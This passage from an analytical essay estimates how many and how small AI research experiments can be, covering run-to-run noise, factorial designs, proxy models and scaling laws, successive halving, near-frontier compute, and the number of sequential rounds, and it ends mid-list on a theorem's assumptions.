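To tell a real gain from luck, a researcher compares the average of several runs that include the change to the average of several that don't. With 16 runs in each group (or "arm"), the difference between the averages has a standard deviation about 0.35 times that of a single run. If the true gain equals one single-run standard deviation, it is 2.8 times the standard deviation of that difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, which is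 enough by the usual convention. A gain half as large needs four times as many runs, about 64 per arm, because the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

In the mathematics setting, half a standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points. Detecting a gain of that size would take 128 runs, or about 4,800 GPU-hours at the average GPU time per run. That is nearly half as many runs as the collection for that setting contains. Large gains take far fewer runs to confirm, and roughly four per arm are enough for a gain of two standard deviations.

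Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The researcher runs both versions with the same random numbers, order of training data and test questions, so some of the random variation affects both scores equally and cancels out. If the random variation in the two scores has a correlation of 0.5, she needs about 8 pairs instead of 16, and at 0.75 she needs about 4, plus a few more because small samples are less reliable. Test questions are easy to share, but sharing the starting parameters may help less, because a new architecture may have no matching parameters and small differences can grow during training.

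Meta's agents use a simpler check. In each round they also train an unchanged copy of the model, and they accept a change only if it beats the copy by 0.0005. Li and colleagues set this threshold from the average difference between earlier repeat runs. If that means the typical gap between two identical models, and if the random differences are roughly normally distributed, a useless change would pass about one time in five. At that rate, 1,097 useless changes would have produced about 230 acceptances, compared with the actual 325. All the changes in a round are compared with the same copy, so if that copy scores badly by chance, several of them look good at once. Li and colleagues describe the acceptances as decisions within the agents' search. Meta separately tested the final model on real users, who made 0.23% more searches.

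Experienced people seem to account for random variation between runs better than current AI models do. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest human experts measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random seeds, which saved runs but risked building on gains that weren't real.

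A researcher can also test every idea once and repeat only the most promising ones. For 100 ideas, 16 runs each plus 16 of the baseline would take 1,616 runs. Testing each idea once and repeating the best five 16 times would take 196 runs including the baseline, about an eighth as many, but it would miss good ideas that had unlucky first runs. If luck varies as much as the true payoffs do, a single run has a correlation of about 0.7 with the true payoff. A forecaster whose predictions also had a correlation of 0.7 with the true payoffs could then rank the ideas as well as the first round of runs, so she could skip that round. If luck varied more, a less accurate forecaster could replace it.

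### Several changes in one run

Statisticians have long used factorial designs, which combine several changes in one experiment. The smallest useful version tests three changes in four runs.

| Run | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | off | on | on |

To estimate the effect of A, the researcher subtracts the average of runs 1 and 4 from the average of runs 2 and 3. B is on in one run of each pair, and so is C, so their effects cancel. She can estimate the effects of B and C in the same way from the same four runs.

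A larger version of the table tests seven changes in eight runs, with each change on in four runs and off in four. Testing the changes one at a time with the same precision would take 32 runs, four for each change and four for the baseline. This fourfold saving grows with the size of the design. Testing 15 changes would take 16 runs instead of 128.

This saving exists only because scores vary randomly between runs. If repeating a run always gave the same score, testing seven changes one at a time would also take eight runs, one for each change and one for the baseline. So factorial designs save runs only for researchers who would otherwise repeat them. For researchers who test each change once, these designs make the results more reliable but don't reduce the number of runs.

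The design also assumes that changes don't interact. Suppose B and C each help but clash when used together. Only run 4 contains both, so its score drops, and A looks better than it is by half the drop. A change that ruins training would spoil half the runs.

Interactions are probably common in machine learning. Wang and colleagues give the example of a new variant of the optimiser Muon. Similar changes had mostly helped in other settings, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted a gain of 0.018 on their error measure. The variant instead caused a loss of 0.036, in a setting where the training recipe already used Muon. Meta's agents make only one change per run to avoid confusing the effects of different changes, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that human experts usually do the same. If interactions are common and few teams repeat their runs, Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess of 1.1 to 1.5 for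 testing more in each experiment is reasonable, though it looks low next to a fourfold ceiling.

### How far research taste can go

Research taste includes proposing ideas, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, so a test of prediction covers only part of it. Jaffe and Sherburn measure more of it by comparing how much compute different researchers need to reach the same result. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research tasks, each with up to 40 hours on one GPU. The same AI coding agent ran the experiments each participant described, so coding skill made little difference. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's score with 2.3 times less compute, although the uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37.

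That ratio doesn't measure how many experiments the model avoided, because it also includes GPU time saved by choosing smaller experiments or cancelling bad ones early. The tasks gave quick and reliable scores, too. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' advantage fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. More thinking may also help. Claude Opus 5 used 1.38 times less compute when they forced it to keep thinking while its experiments ran, but the range (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement.

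AI models still do worse than people on a different test, Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which measures how often they pick the same one of two AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers would. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for guessing. However, the proposal researchers prefer may not be the one that would have worked.

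Forecasters rely on a very small survey to estimate how much researchers differ in ability. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and 3.25 times for experiment selection alone. Eight friends' answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, and a speedup is not the same as a reduction in the number of runs. Still, 3.25 is close to the other figures for choosing better experiments.

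Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite pay gaps between researchers as evidence that skill varies widely. Epoch AI says the highest-paid AI researchers may earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoc, but calls superior skill the "naive explanation" for the gap.

Kokotajlo and Lifland go much further, estimating that an AI at the limits of intelligence could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at selecting experiments. They think so mainly because returns don't seem to diminish sharply towards the top of the human range and humans are probably not near the limits of intelligence. They also argue that taste is heavy-tailed among people, so a much larger population would probably contain someone about ten times better than today's best. They describe this part of the argument as highly speculative.

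The example project's 600 runs could not be reduced by a factor of 1,000, because even a researcher who knew the answer at the start would need one run to show that it worked, a 600-fold reduction. If the new method were better by one standard deviation, confirming the improvement would take 32 runs without pairing, a reduction of about 19-fold.

For larger searches, suppose a researcher with imperfect predictions ranks all her ideas by predicted payoff and tests them in that order. The table shows roughly how many runs she would need in a typical case to reach the best idea if payoffs were normally distributed. A perfect forecaster would need one run, so each number is also the largest factor by which better predictions could reduce the number of runs.

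| Ideas on the list | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 170 | 55 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 1,300 | 280 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 74,000 | 7,900 | 370 |

If the best humans had r = 0.3, a 1,000-fold saving would be possible with a list of about 10,000 ideas. If they had r = 0.7, it would take about ten million ideas. Nobody has measured r for top researchers on large training runs, so the possible saving is very uncertain. These numbers also overstate it, because a project rarely needs the single best idea on the list. If the tenth best would do almost as well, the researcher finds a good enough idea much sooner, and a perfect forecaster would save fewer experiments.

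All of these ceilings assume that the list of ideas stays the same, so the 1,000-fold claim could still be true if an AI system thought of ideas that no human would have listed. There is little sign of this so far. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the final solutions other models had chosen, and it found none with a structural component that was new to the literature. It found none in the human experts' solutions either, so the tasks may have been too short or too easy to require such ideas.

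## Estimating how small experiments can be

Besides running fewer experiments, the team in the example project could make each one smaller. If it could learn as much from one GPU-day per run as from 10, it would need 600 GPU-days instead of 6,000. The team could train a smaller model, train for less time, or do the same calculations with faster code. Smaller models and shorter runs help only if their results predict full-size results. Faster code doesn't change the results, but the chip's top speed limits how much time it can save.

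### Small models

A proxy model is a small model that researchers test in place of a large one. This saves a lot of compute because larger models also need more training data. If parameters and data grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the model's size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million parameters, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

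Researchers usually compare language models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data. The most common form is:

loss = ε + a/p^α + b/d^β

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training data. Researchers fit the other five numbers to the results of their runs. One of them, ε, is the irreducible loss, which a model would approach with unlimited parameters and data.

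Earlier studies found scaling laws unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues, from Meta and New York University, blame poor tuning of hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, such as how much each training step changes the model (the learning rate). They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. With 4 random combinations of settings per model size, they found no law, and with 16 they couldn't fit one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but predicted larger models poorly. With 256, its predictions were accurate.

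Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would therefore need about 13 tries on average to find a good combination for the smaller model and about 4 for the larger one. Even so, testing 256 combinations at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters takes about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

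Scaling laws become less reliable further from the data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the tested sizes and drifted apart beyond them, because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Their law worked for a model eight times as large as the biggest one in the fit, but DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, has about 20,000 times as many parameters as that one.

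Researchers took nearly three years to settle whether a transformer, the network design behind most language models, should normalise the numbers passing through it before or after each block of calculations. They found that normalising before was better. Lourie and colleagues used their method to reach the same answer with models of up to 134 million parameters, using about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model. But they knew the answer in advance, and the result depended partly on judgement. When they let each design have its own irreducible loss, normalising afterwards seemed to work better at sizes larger than they had tested.

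The method also works only for changes to the model. If a researcher changes the training data instead, two models with the same loss can have different abilities, so the researcher can no longer tell from the loss which is better.

Proxy models can also help researchers choose settings for a large model. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, because a wider layer adds up more inputs, so the same learning rate changes its output more at each step. Maximal update parametrisation rescales each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to its width, so that outputs change by about the same amount at every size. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the general rule, in which the researcher finds the best setting for the small model and multiplies it by a factor that depends on how much wider and deeper the large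 model is. This replaces many large tuning runs with small ones, but it doesn't show whether a new method is better than an old one.

### Shorter runs

To see how much successive halving can save, suppose a researcher has 64 candidates, and testing each one properly takes a full run. She first trains each candidate for 1/64 of the full length and keeps the best quarter. She repeats this with longer runs until one candidate is left. (Despite the name, this version drops three-quarters of the candidates each time.)

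| Round | Candidates | Length of each run | Compute, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1/64 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | full | 1 |

The total compute equals that of 4 full runs instead of 64, a 16-fold reduction. If each surviving run can continue from where it stopped, the total falls to 3.25 full runs.

However, successive halving turns one round of experiments into four. On the example project's 100 GPUs, 64 full runs would take 6.4 days, or 7.4 with a day of analysis. Successive halving takes about 1.5 days of running time. If the team spends a day on analysis after every round, the total is about 5.5 days, so a 16-fold saving in compute makes the work only 1.4 times as fast. If a program picks the survivors and the team analyses only the final result, the total is about 2.5 days, three times as fast as doing all 64 full runs.

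All this works only if early rankings predict final ones well enough to keep the eventual winner in the top quarter at each cut. If first-round scores have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores, and both are normally distributed, the best of the 64 candidates survives the first cut about 90% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5 it survives about 70% of the time, and at 0.3 about half. Losing the best candidate matters most if gains are heavy-tailed.

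Early rankings of optimisers are often wrong. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the usual choice, with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The learning rate normally falls in the last phase of training, and the loss curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed several times during that phase. A researcher who stopped the runs before then could have picked the wrong optimiser.

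She could instead give each short run a complete schedule, including the final phase. But the model would then see less data per parameter, which also changes the ranking. Muon was the best optimiser at the standard ratio of about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, but Kron and Soap overtook it at eight times that ratio. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) therefore recommends testing optimisers at several model sizes and several amounts of data per parameter, which takes more runs.

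### Whether a small gain predicts a large one

A researcher who tests a new method on a small model wants to know whether its advantage will hold in a large one. The usual measure of this advantage is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new method needs, so a gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lets this gain vary with compute. A small test estimates the full-scale gain correctly if the gain is the same at every scale, overestimates it if the gain shrinks with scale, and underestimates it if the gain grows. In the last case, if the gain is below 1 at small scale, the researcher may discard a method that would have been better at full scale.

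In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago sorted seven well-known advances into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent ones, which help a lot at high compute but do little or even cause harm at low compute. The team used the papers that introduced the methods to estimate most of the gains.

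| Advance | What it does | Estimated gain | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates all the words of a text to one another at once | 20 to 50 | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each token | 7 to 11 | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Skips most pairs of words | 4.8 to 7 | Dependent |
| Multi-query attention | Stores less data while generating text | 1 in training, but text generation about 12 times as fast | Dependent |
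| Rotary position embeddings | Encode word order as rotations | 1.7 | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.67 | Independent |
| FlashAttention | Does the same calculations in an order that suits the chip's memory | 1, but 2 to 4 times as fast | Independent |

They then tested all of these except the transformer and mixture of experts on two scaled-down copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, a twelfth of the number needed to fully train such a model. The next table shows their results alongside two other comparisons.

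| Change | Gain at smaller scale | Gain at larger scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 (50 million parameters) | 1.35 (110 million) | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 (50 million) | 1.42 (110 million) | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 (50 million) | 1.80 (110 million) | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 (50 million) | 0.93 (110 million) | Sanderson and colleagues |
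| Sparse attention | 0.52 (50 million) | 0.96 (110 million) | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Best new optimisers instead of AdamW | 1.4 (0.1 billion) | 1.1 (1.2 billion) | Wen and colleagues |
| Transformer instead of LSTM, an older design | 7.9 (easy loss target) | 29 (harder target) | Gundlach and colleagues |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that their tests support the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent methods. The two compute-dependent methods harmed the small model and barely harmed the larger one, while the compute-independent methods helped both. But the tests are weak evidence that compute-dependent methods help at scale, because neither one beat the unmodified model on this measure and the larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one.

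In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model (3.418 compared with 3.542). By the study's definition, this should give a gain above 1, but the study reports 0.96, which is hard to explain. The combined gain of the compute-independent methods also fell, roughly halving when the model doubled in size, so a team that had measured it only in the small model would have overestimated it for the larger one.

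Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, found a sharper division between advances whose gains depend on scale and those whose gains don't. They trained transformers and LSTMs of up to about 30 million parameters and extrapolated to 2017 levels of compute, where the transformer's gain would be about 77-fold. A transformer with four of the changes made since 2017 scaled almost exactly like one without them, so those changes seem to give about the same gain at every scale. Extrapolating further, to 2023 levels of compute, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The transformer and a better balance between parameters and data, which both depend on scale, account for a factor of about 1,300, and the other advances they included account for a factor of only about 2.6.

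That estimate relies on the kind of long extrapolation that Lourie and colleagues warn about. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that better hyperparameters might have helped the LSTM, since there is little published guidance on scaling one. Still, the transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient at the easy loss target, so a researcher would have picked it even from a small test and been wrong only about the size of the gain.

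Methods that lose at small scale but win at large scale are a bigger problem, and nobody knows how common they are. Labs that screen ideas on small models rarely test the rejected ones on large models, so they have no record of which would have worked.

### Near-frontier experiments

More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, unless the experiments that matter grow with the largest training run. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers the objection that only near-frontier experiments, which use a fixed share (such as 1%) of that run's compute, are informative. A laboratory can run this many of them:

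E = 100 × C_total / C_frontier

C_total is the compute available for experiments over some period, and C_frontier is the compute of the largest training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent 9.6% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs, which gives a rough idea of E. If a single run had used all of that 9.6%, the remaining compute would have been enough for about 940 near-frontier experiments. The real number was probably higher, since the 9.6% covers several models, but OpenAI also needed compute for other things. The example project would have used more than half of the 940.

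The formula doesn't include algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms become twice as efficient and the laboratory uses the gain to train a better model with the same compute, E stays the same. The laboratory could instead halve the compute of its largest run, which would double E, but its best model would then be no better. With a fixed stock of chips, better software would therefore give researchers more experiments only if they stopped improving their best model. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how easily labour can replace compute also depend on whether experiments have to grow with the frontier.

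Davidson gives two replies. First, researchers may not need near-frontier experiments, because they could extrapolate from runs that use an ever smaller share of the laboratory's compute. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over the past ten years. If these experiments limited progress, algorithms should have improved more slowly than they did.

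Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This estimate covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether progress slowed within it. Gundlach and colleagues think growth in compute may explain most of the progress, since the transformer's advantage increases with scale. If so, the estimate is weak evidence about progress on a fixed stock of chips.

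Davidson's second reply may fail because the world's E is not the same as a single laboratory's E. If a laboratory spends 100 times as much on both its largest run and its experiments, it can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Leading laboratories may have done this by taking a growing share of the world's chips. In that case, progress may have continued because E stayed the same where the important discoveries happened. Davidson's first reply doesn't depend on the history of E.

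In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), who worked on the Chicago study, disagrees with both replies. He argues that leading laboratories now call an experiment small if it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which are powerful GPUs, and that a run of this size would have been enormous a few years ago. He thinks such experiments probably reveal promising compute-dependent methods without constant frontier runs. That supports part of Davidson's first reply, but it also suggests that the smallest useful run grows over time.

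*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly documented models, and estimates how much compute was used for the paper that introduced each one. About half of the methods would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. Nine needed almost no compute, because they produce the same results as older methods and only their speed had to be tested.

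Among the rest, compute per paper grew about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If the two trends are comparable, compute per paper fell by almost 40% a year relative to the training compute of a notable model. At these rates, experiments would grow only about 20-fold while training runs grow 100-fold. This contradicts the idea that experiments need a fixed share of frontier compute, though they still grow.

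Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, secret methods and most of the later work that checked whether the methods still worked at larger scale. They also cover all the runs in a paper together, not the size of a single run. So they are better evidence about discovering a method than about deciding whether to put it into an expensive model, and that decision may still require runs near the frontier.

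The experiments behind the transformer were small in absolute terms but near-frontier for their time. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of a frontier training run in 2025, but about 3% of the compute used for the most expensive rival system in Sanderson and colleagues' comparison.

Laboratories try ideas on small models before larger ones. The number of near-frontier runs therefore limits how many ideas a laboratory can confirm, while the number it can screen depends on much smaller runs.

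### Faster training code

Faster code shortens a run without changing the model, so the result of a test should be the same. In Sanderson and colleagues' tests, for example, FlashAttention reduced training time from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 minutes to 320 for the larger one.

AI agents can already make small training programs much faster. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 experiments each to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set quality on one GPU. The starting program took 600 seconds. The best of six research systems that used Claude Opus 5 cut this to 210 seconds, and the other five cut it to 240 or 270. A conventional search program that could only adjust preset settings cut it to 510.

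The drop from 600 to 210 seconds came from both faster code and better algorithms, because the agents could also change the model and the optimiser. Some of it may be luck, since every candidate ran with the same random seed and the agents kept the best of up to 100. To check whether the discoveries helped in longer runs, Chen and colleagues gave an agent system the ideas from all nine of their efficiency contests, including this one, and told it to build the best model it could. In a one-hour run, the new model reached a lower loss than the starting program with the same amount of data and about the same number of parameters. The ideas therefore still helped when training took six times as long, but Chen and colleagues did not test them on a larger model.

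Researchers can keep speeding up code only until they reach the limits of the hardware. A chip can do a fixed number of operations per second, and training code reaches only part of that speed because the chip spends time waiting for data from memory or other chips. If a team's code runs at 40% of the top speed, perfect code would be 2.5 times as fast. After a 1.5-fold speedup, the code would run at 60% of the top speed, and the team could gain at most about another 1.7-fold. Lower-precision number formats can raise the top speed, but they may change the results of training. Algorithms that need fewer operations don't have this particular limit, so forecasters shouldn't extrapolate code speedups as if they were improvements in algorithms.

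Faster code reduces both the compute a run needs and the time it takes. In the example project, a 2.5-fold speedup cuts the compute time from 60 days to 24 and the total run length over all rounds from 20 days to 8. With 20 days of overhead, the project takes 44 days instead of 80. But the speedup doesn't necessarily give the laboratory more near-frontier experiments. If the largest training run speeds up by the same factor and the laboratory uses the time saved to train a larger model, E is unchanged. E rises only if the code for experiments was slower than the code for the largest run and catches up.

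### Stating the smallest useful size

A claim that "experiments could be 100 times smaller" is hard to judge unless it includes the kind of change being tested, the size of the test and the evidence that the test works. A better claim would be that, for changes to the optimiser, runs with a sixteenth of the compute picked the same winner as full-size runs in 18 of 20 past comparisons. That result would still be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The 20 comparisons should also include some changes that did badly in the small runs, because otherwise they can't reveal good ideas that the small runs rejected.

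*Signal and Noise* (2025) describes two ways to check a small test. Decision accuracy is how often the small test picks the same winner as a large run, and scaling-law prediction error is how far a large model's predicted result is from its actual one. Decision accuracy is enough for a team that only wants to screen ideas, but forecasting how much better the next model will be also requires a low prediction error.

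The estimate should also include the compute for checking the winners at full size. If each small test uses a fraction s of a full run's compute, and the team repeats a fraction f of its tests at full size, the average compute per test is s + f of a full run. Suppose the example team shrinks its 600 runs to a sixteenth and repeats the best 20 at full size. Then s is 1/16, f is 1/30, and the saving is about 10-fold instead of 16-fold. Shrinking the tests to 1/256 raises the saving only to about 27-fold, and no proxy can raise it above 30-fold while the team repeats one test in 30 at full size.

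Forecasters also have to estimate whether the smallest useful run stays the same size as frontier models grow, grows in proportion to them, or grows more slowly than they do, as Barnett's figures suggest. If it stays the same size, more efficient algorithms and more chips both allow more experiments. If it grows in proportion, researchers can run more experiments only if the number of chips for experiments grows faster than the number used for the largest run.

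A team should repeat a comparison at a larger size if it sees any of these signs that a proxy has failed:

- The winner changes between two small sizes. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) gives an example in which researchers had to choose how often to repeat a limited set of training data. Repeating it 36 times beat 24 times for a model of 35 million parameters, but 24 times was clearly better at 80 million.
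- The gain shrinks or grows steadily with size, as it did for Wen and colleagues' optimisers. A gain of 1.4 that falls to 1.1 within the tested range may disappear altogether in a much larger model.
- More tuning of the old method removes the gain. Wen and colleagues made a standard recipe up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters by changing only its learning rate, and many published optimisers claim gains no larger than that.
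- Larger models are no easier to tune than small ones. Lourie and colleagues saw little improvement with size for transformers that normalise after each block, and they treat this as a warning that settings may not transfer.
- A scaling law fitted to two sizes misses the result at a third.
- Models with the same loss get different scores on tests of ability, which is most likely after a change in the training data.
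- The loss curves of two candidates are still crossing when the short run ends.

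## Estimating how many rounds must stay sequential

Even with unlimited GPUs, the example project would take 40 days. The team can shorten this by needing fewer rounds or by finishing each round faster. How much time it can save depends on why some work has to wait for other work. Within a training run, each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. Between runs, a researcher often cannot design the next experiment until she has seen the last result.

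### Steps inside a training run

A training program works through its data in batches. At each step it measures the model's errors on one batch, calculates the gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce those errors, and changes them slightly. The next step needs the changed parameters, so the program cannot do step 500 before step 499, however many chips it has.

Extra chips can still shorten a run by handling larger batches. A gradient from a few examples is noisy, and averaging over more examples makes it more accurate, so the program needs fewer steps. Once the batch is large enough to make the gradient nearly exact, more examples only confirm the same direction. Researchers call the size at which the benefit starts to run out the critical batch size. It varies between tasks and between stages of training. A common approximation is:

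steps = S_min × (1 + B*/B)

B is the batch size, B* is the critical batch size and S_min is the number of steps the run would need with enormous batches. The table applies the formula to one run of the example project, assuming that its 10 GPUs handle a batch of exactly the critical size and that extra GPUs lose no time exchanging data.

| Batch size | GPUs | Steps, as a multiple of S_min | Run length | Compute |
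|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the critical size | 5 | 3 | 1.5 days | 7.5 GPU-days |
| Critical size | 10 | 2 | 1 day | 10 GPU-days |
| 4 times the critical size | 40 | 1.25 | 0.63 days | 25 GPU-days |
| 16 times the critical size | 160 | 1.06 | 0.53 days | 85 GPU-days |

Going from 5 GPUs to 10 shortens the run by a third and uses a third more compute. Going from 40 to 160 shortens it by only 15% and uses 3.4 times as much compute. The run takes at least half a day on any number of GPUs.

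Larger batches make sense only when GPUs would otherwise sit idle. The example project has more runs than its 100 GPUs can handle at once, so giving each run 40 GPUs would raise the project's compute time from 60 days to 150.

Better algorithms can reduce the number of steps. In one contest run by Chen and colleagues, agents had to train a small language model to a set quality in as few parameter updates as possible, within 600 seconds on one GPU. The starting program needed 761 updates and the best one found needed 267. Chen and colleagues then reran training with two programs from this contest for an hour. After half an hour, the two had needed 30% and 40% fewer updates than the starting program to reach the same quality, but by the end of the hour the starting program was slightly better than both.

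Research can therefore shorten the sequence of steps, but each step still has to follow the one before. Trammell builds his growth model around this kind of limit.

### Why experiments wait for one another

The waiting between runs has several causes, and better thinking removes some of them more easily than others.

| Why the next experiment waits | Example | What removes the wait |
|---|---|---|
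| It needs something an earlier run produced | Further training of a model that is not finished yet | Starting from an older model, if that gives the same answer |
| Its design depends on an earlier result | Choosing a new learning rate after seeing whether the last one worked | Predicting the result, or preparing for several results at once |
| No GPU is free | Thirty runs sharing room for ten | More GPUs, or fewer or smaller runs |
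| Habit | Testing six model widths one after another | Launching all six together |

Experiments that wait only because of GPU queues or habit do not count towards R, because they could run side by side. Experiments that must wait for a trained model do count, and good judgement does little to avoid that wait. Better thinking can help mainly where an experiment's design depends on earlier results.

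Suppose a project is a chain of 20 experiments, each with two possible results that call for different follow-ups. Running them one at a time takes 20 rounds. A researcher could instead predict the upcoming results and launch four experiments at once, as if the predictions were right. Whenever a prediction turned out wrong, she would discard the runs that relied on it and start again from that point.

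| Chance that each prediction is right | Rounds needed | Runs launched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 11 | about 44 |
| 70% | about 8 | about 32 |
| 90% | about 6 | about 24 |
| 100% | 5 | 20 |

A researcher who guesses at random nearly halves the rounds but launches more than twice as many runs. With 90% accuracy, she cuts the rounds to less than a third while launching about 20% more runs. Better forecasting therefore saves both rounds and runs, but she can save rounds only if the laboratory has GPUs for runs she may discard.

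### Trading rounds for runs

A learning rate that is too high makes training diverge, meaning the loss grows instead of falling. Suppose a researcher has 1,024 learning rates in increasing order, knows that the lowest one works, and wants the highest one that doesn't diverge. Testing the middle one rules out half the list. Repeating this until one is left takes 10 runs in 10 rounds, because 1,024 halved ten times is one.

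With more runs per round, she needs fewer rounds. If she tests k evenly spaced settings at once, the results narrow the list to one of k + 1 equal parts. She has found the answer after R rounds if (k + 1)^R is at least 1,024. In the table, as in the example project, each run takes a day on 10 GPUs and each round needs a day of analysis.

| Rounds | Runs per round | Total runs | Time with 100 GPUs | Time with unlimited GPUs |
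|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 days | 20 days |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 10 days | 10 days |
| 3 | 9, 9 and 10 | 28 | 6 days | 6 days |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | about 8 days | 4 days |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | about 103 days | 2 days |

Cutting the search from 10 rounds to 5 takes only 5 extra runs, while cutting it from 2 rounds to 1 takes 961 more. With 100 GPUs, 3 rounds are fastest. Fewer rounds would make the search slower because runs would have to queue.

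If all 1,024 settings are equally likely, no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than 10 runs, because a yes-or-no result can at best halve the list. Knowing something about the settings beforehand can shorten the search. If a rule for scaling up from small models narrows the list to 32 settings, a researcher needs five rounds of one run, or one round of 31. She could also learn more than a yes or no from each run, for example by judging from the loss curve how close it came to diverging.

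Random variation requires more runs but not necessarily more rounds. If settings near the limit diverge only sometimes, she can repeat each test three times in the same round.

This search gains so much from extra rounds because the settings are in order, so one result rules out many of them. With 1,024 unrelated ideas, a result rules out only the idea she tested. If results didn't vary by chance, she could test all the ideas in a single round and would save nothing by using more. Since they do vary, she would rather test every idea roughly first, then use her remaining runs on the promising ones, which takes more than one round.

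### How few rounds can be enough

Computer scientists have worked out how many rounds that kind of selection needs. In *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017) consider n coins, each with its own unknown chance of landing heads. The aim is to find the coin most likely to land heads, or more generally the k best coins. Each toss stands for one run of an experiment with an uncertain result. In each round, the researcher chooses all the tosses before seeing any of their results.

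They proved that an algorithm with r rounds can find the best coin, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, using a number of tosses of the order of:

(n / Δ²) × (ilog_r(n) + log(1/δ))

Δ is the gap between the best coin's chance of heads and the second best's. The term ilog_r(n) is the logarithm of n applied r times, with a minimum of 1. For 1,000 coins, using natural logarithms, it is 6.9 with one round, 1.9 with two and 1 with three or more. The paper also proves a lower limit of nearly the same form, so no algorithm could do much better in the worst case.

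In the worst case, extra rounds stop helping after roughly log* n rounds, where log* n is the number of times one has to take the logarithm of n before the result drops to 1 or below. This grows so slowly that five rounds are enough for any realistic n. Earlier algorithms that used equally few tosses needed a number of rounds proportional to log n.

Those earlier methods halve the list each time, which takes 16 rounds for 65,536 coins. The new algorithm tosses every coin equally often, keeps the best-looking ones, and uses the saved tosses to test them more thoroughly. The more accurate estimates let it drop a much larger share of the remaining coins in the next round.

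For 1,000 options and 95% reliability, the algorithm's settings imply that testing in one round takes about 40% more tosses than testing in two. A laboratory with enough GPUs would therefore waste only a modest amount of compute by testing the whole list in one round, unlike in the learning-rate search.

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The list of options is complete before the first round.
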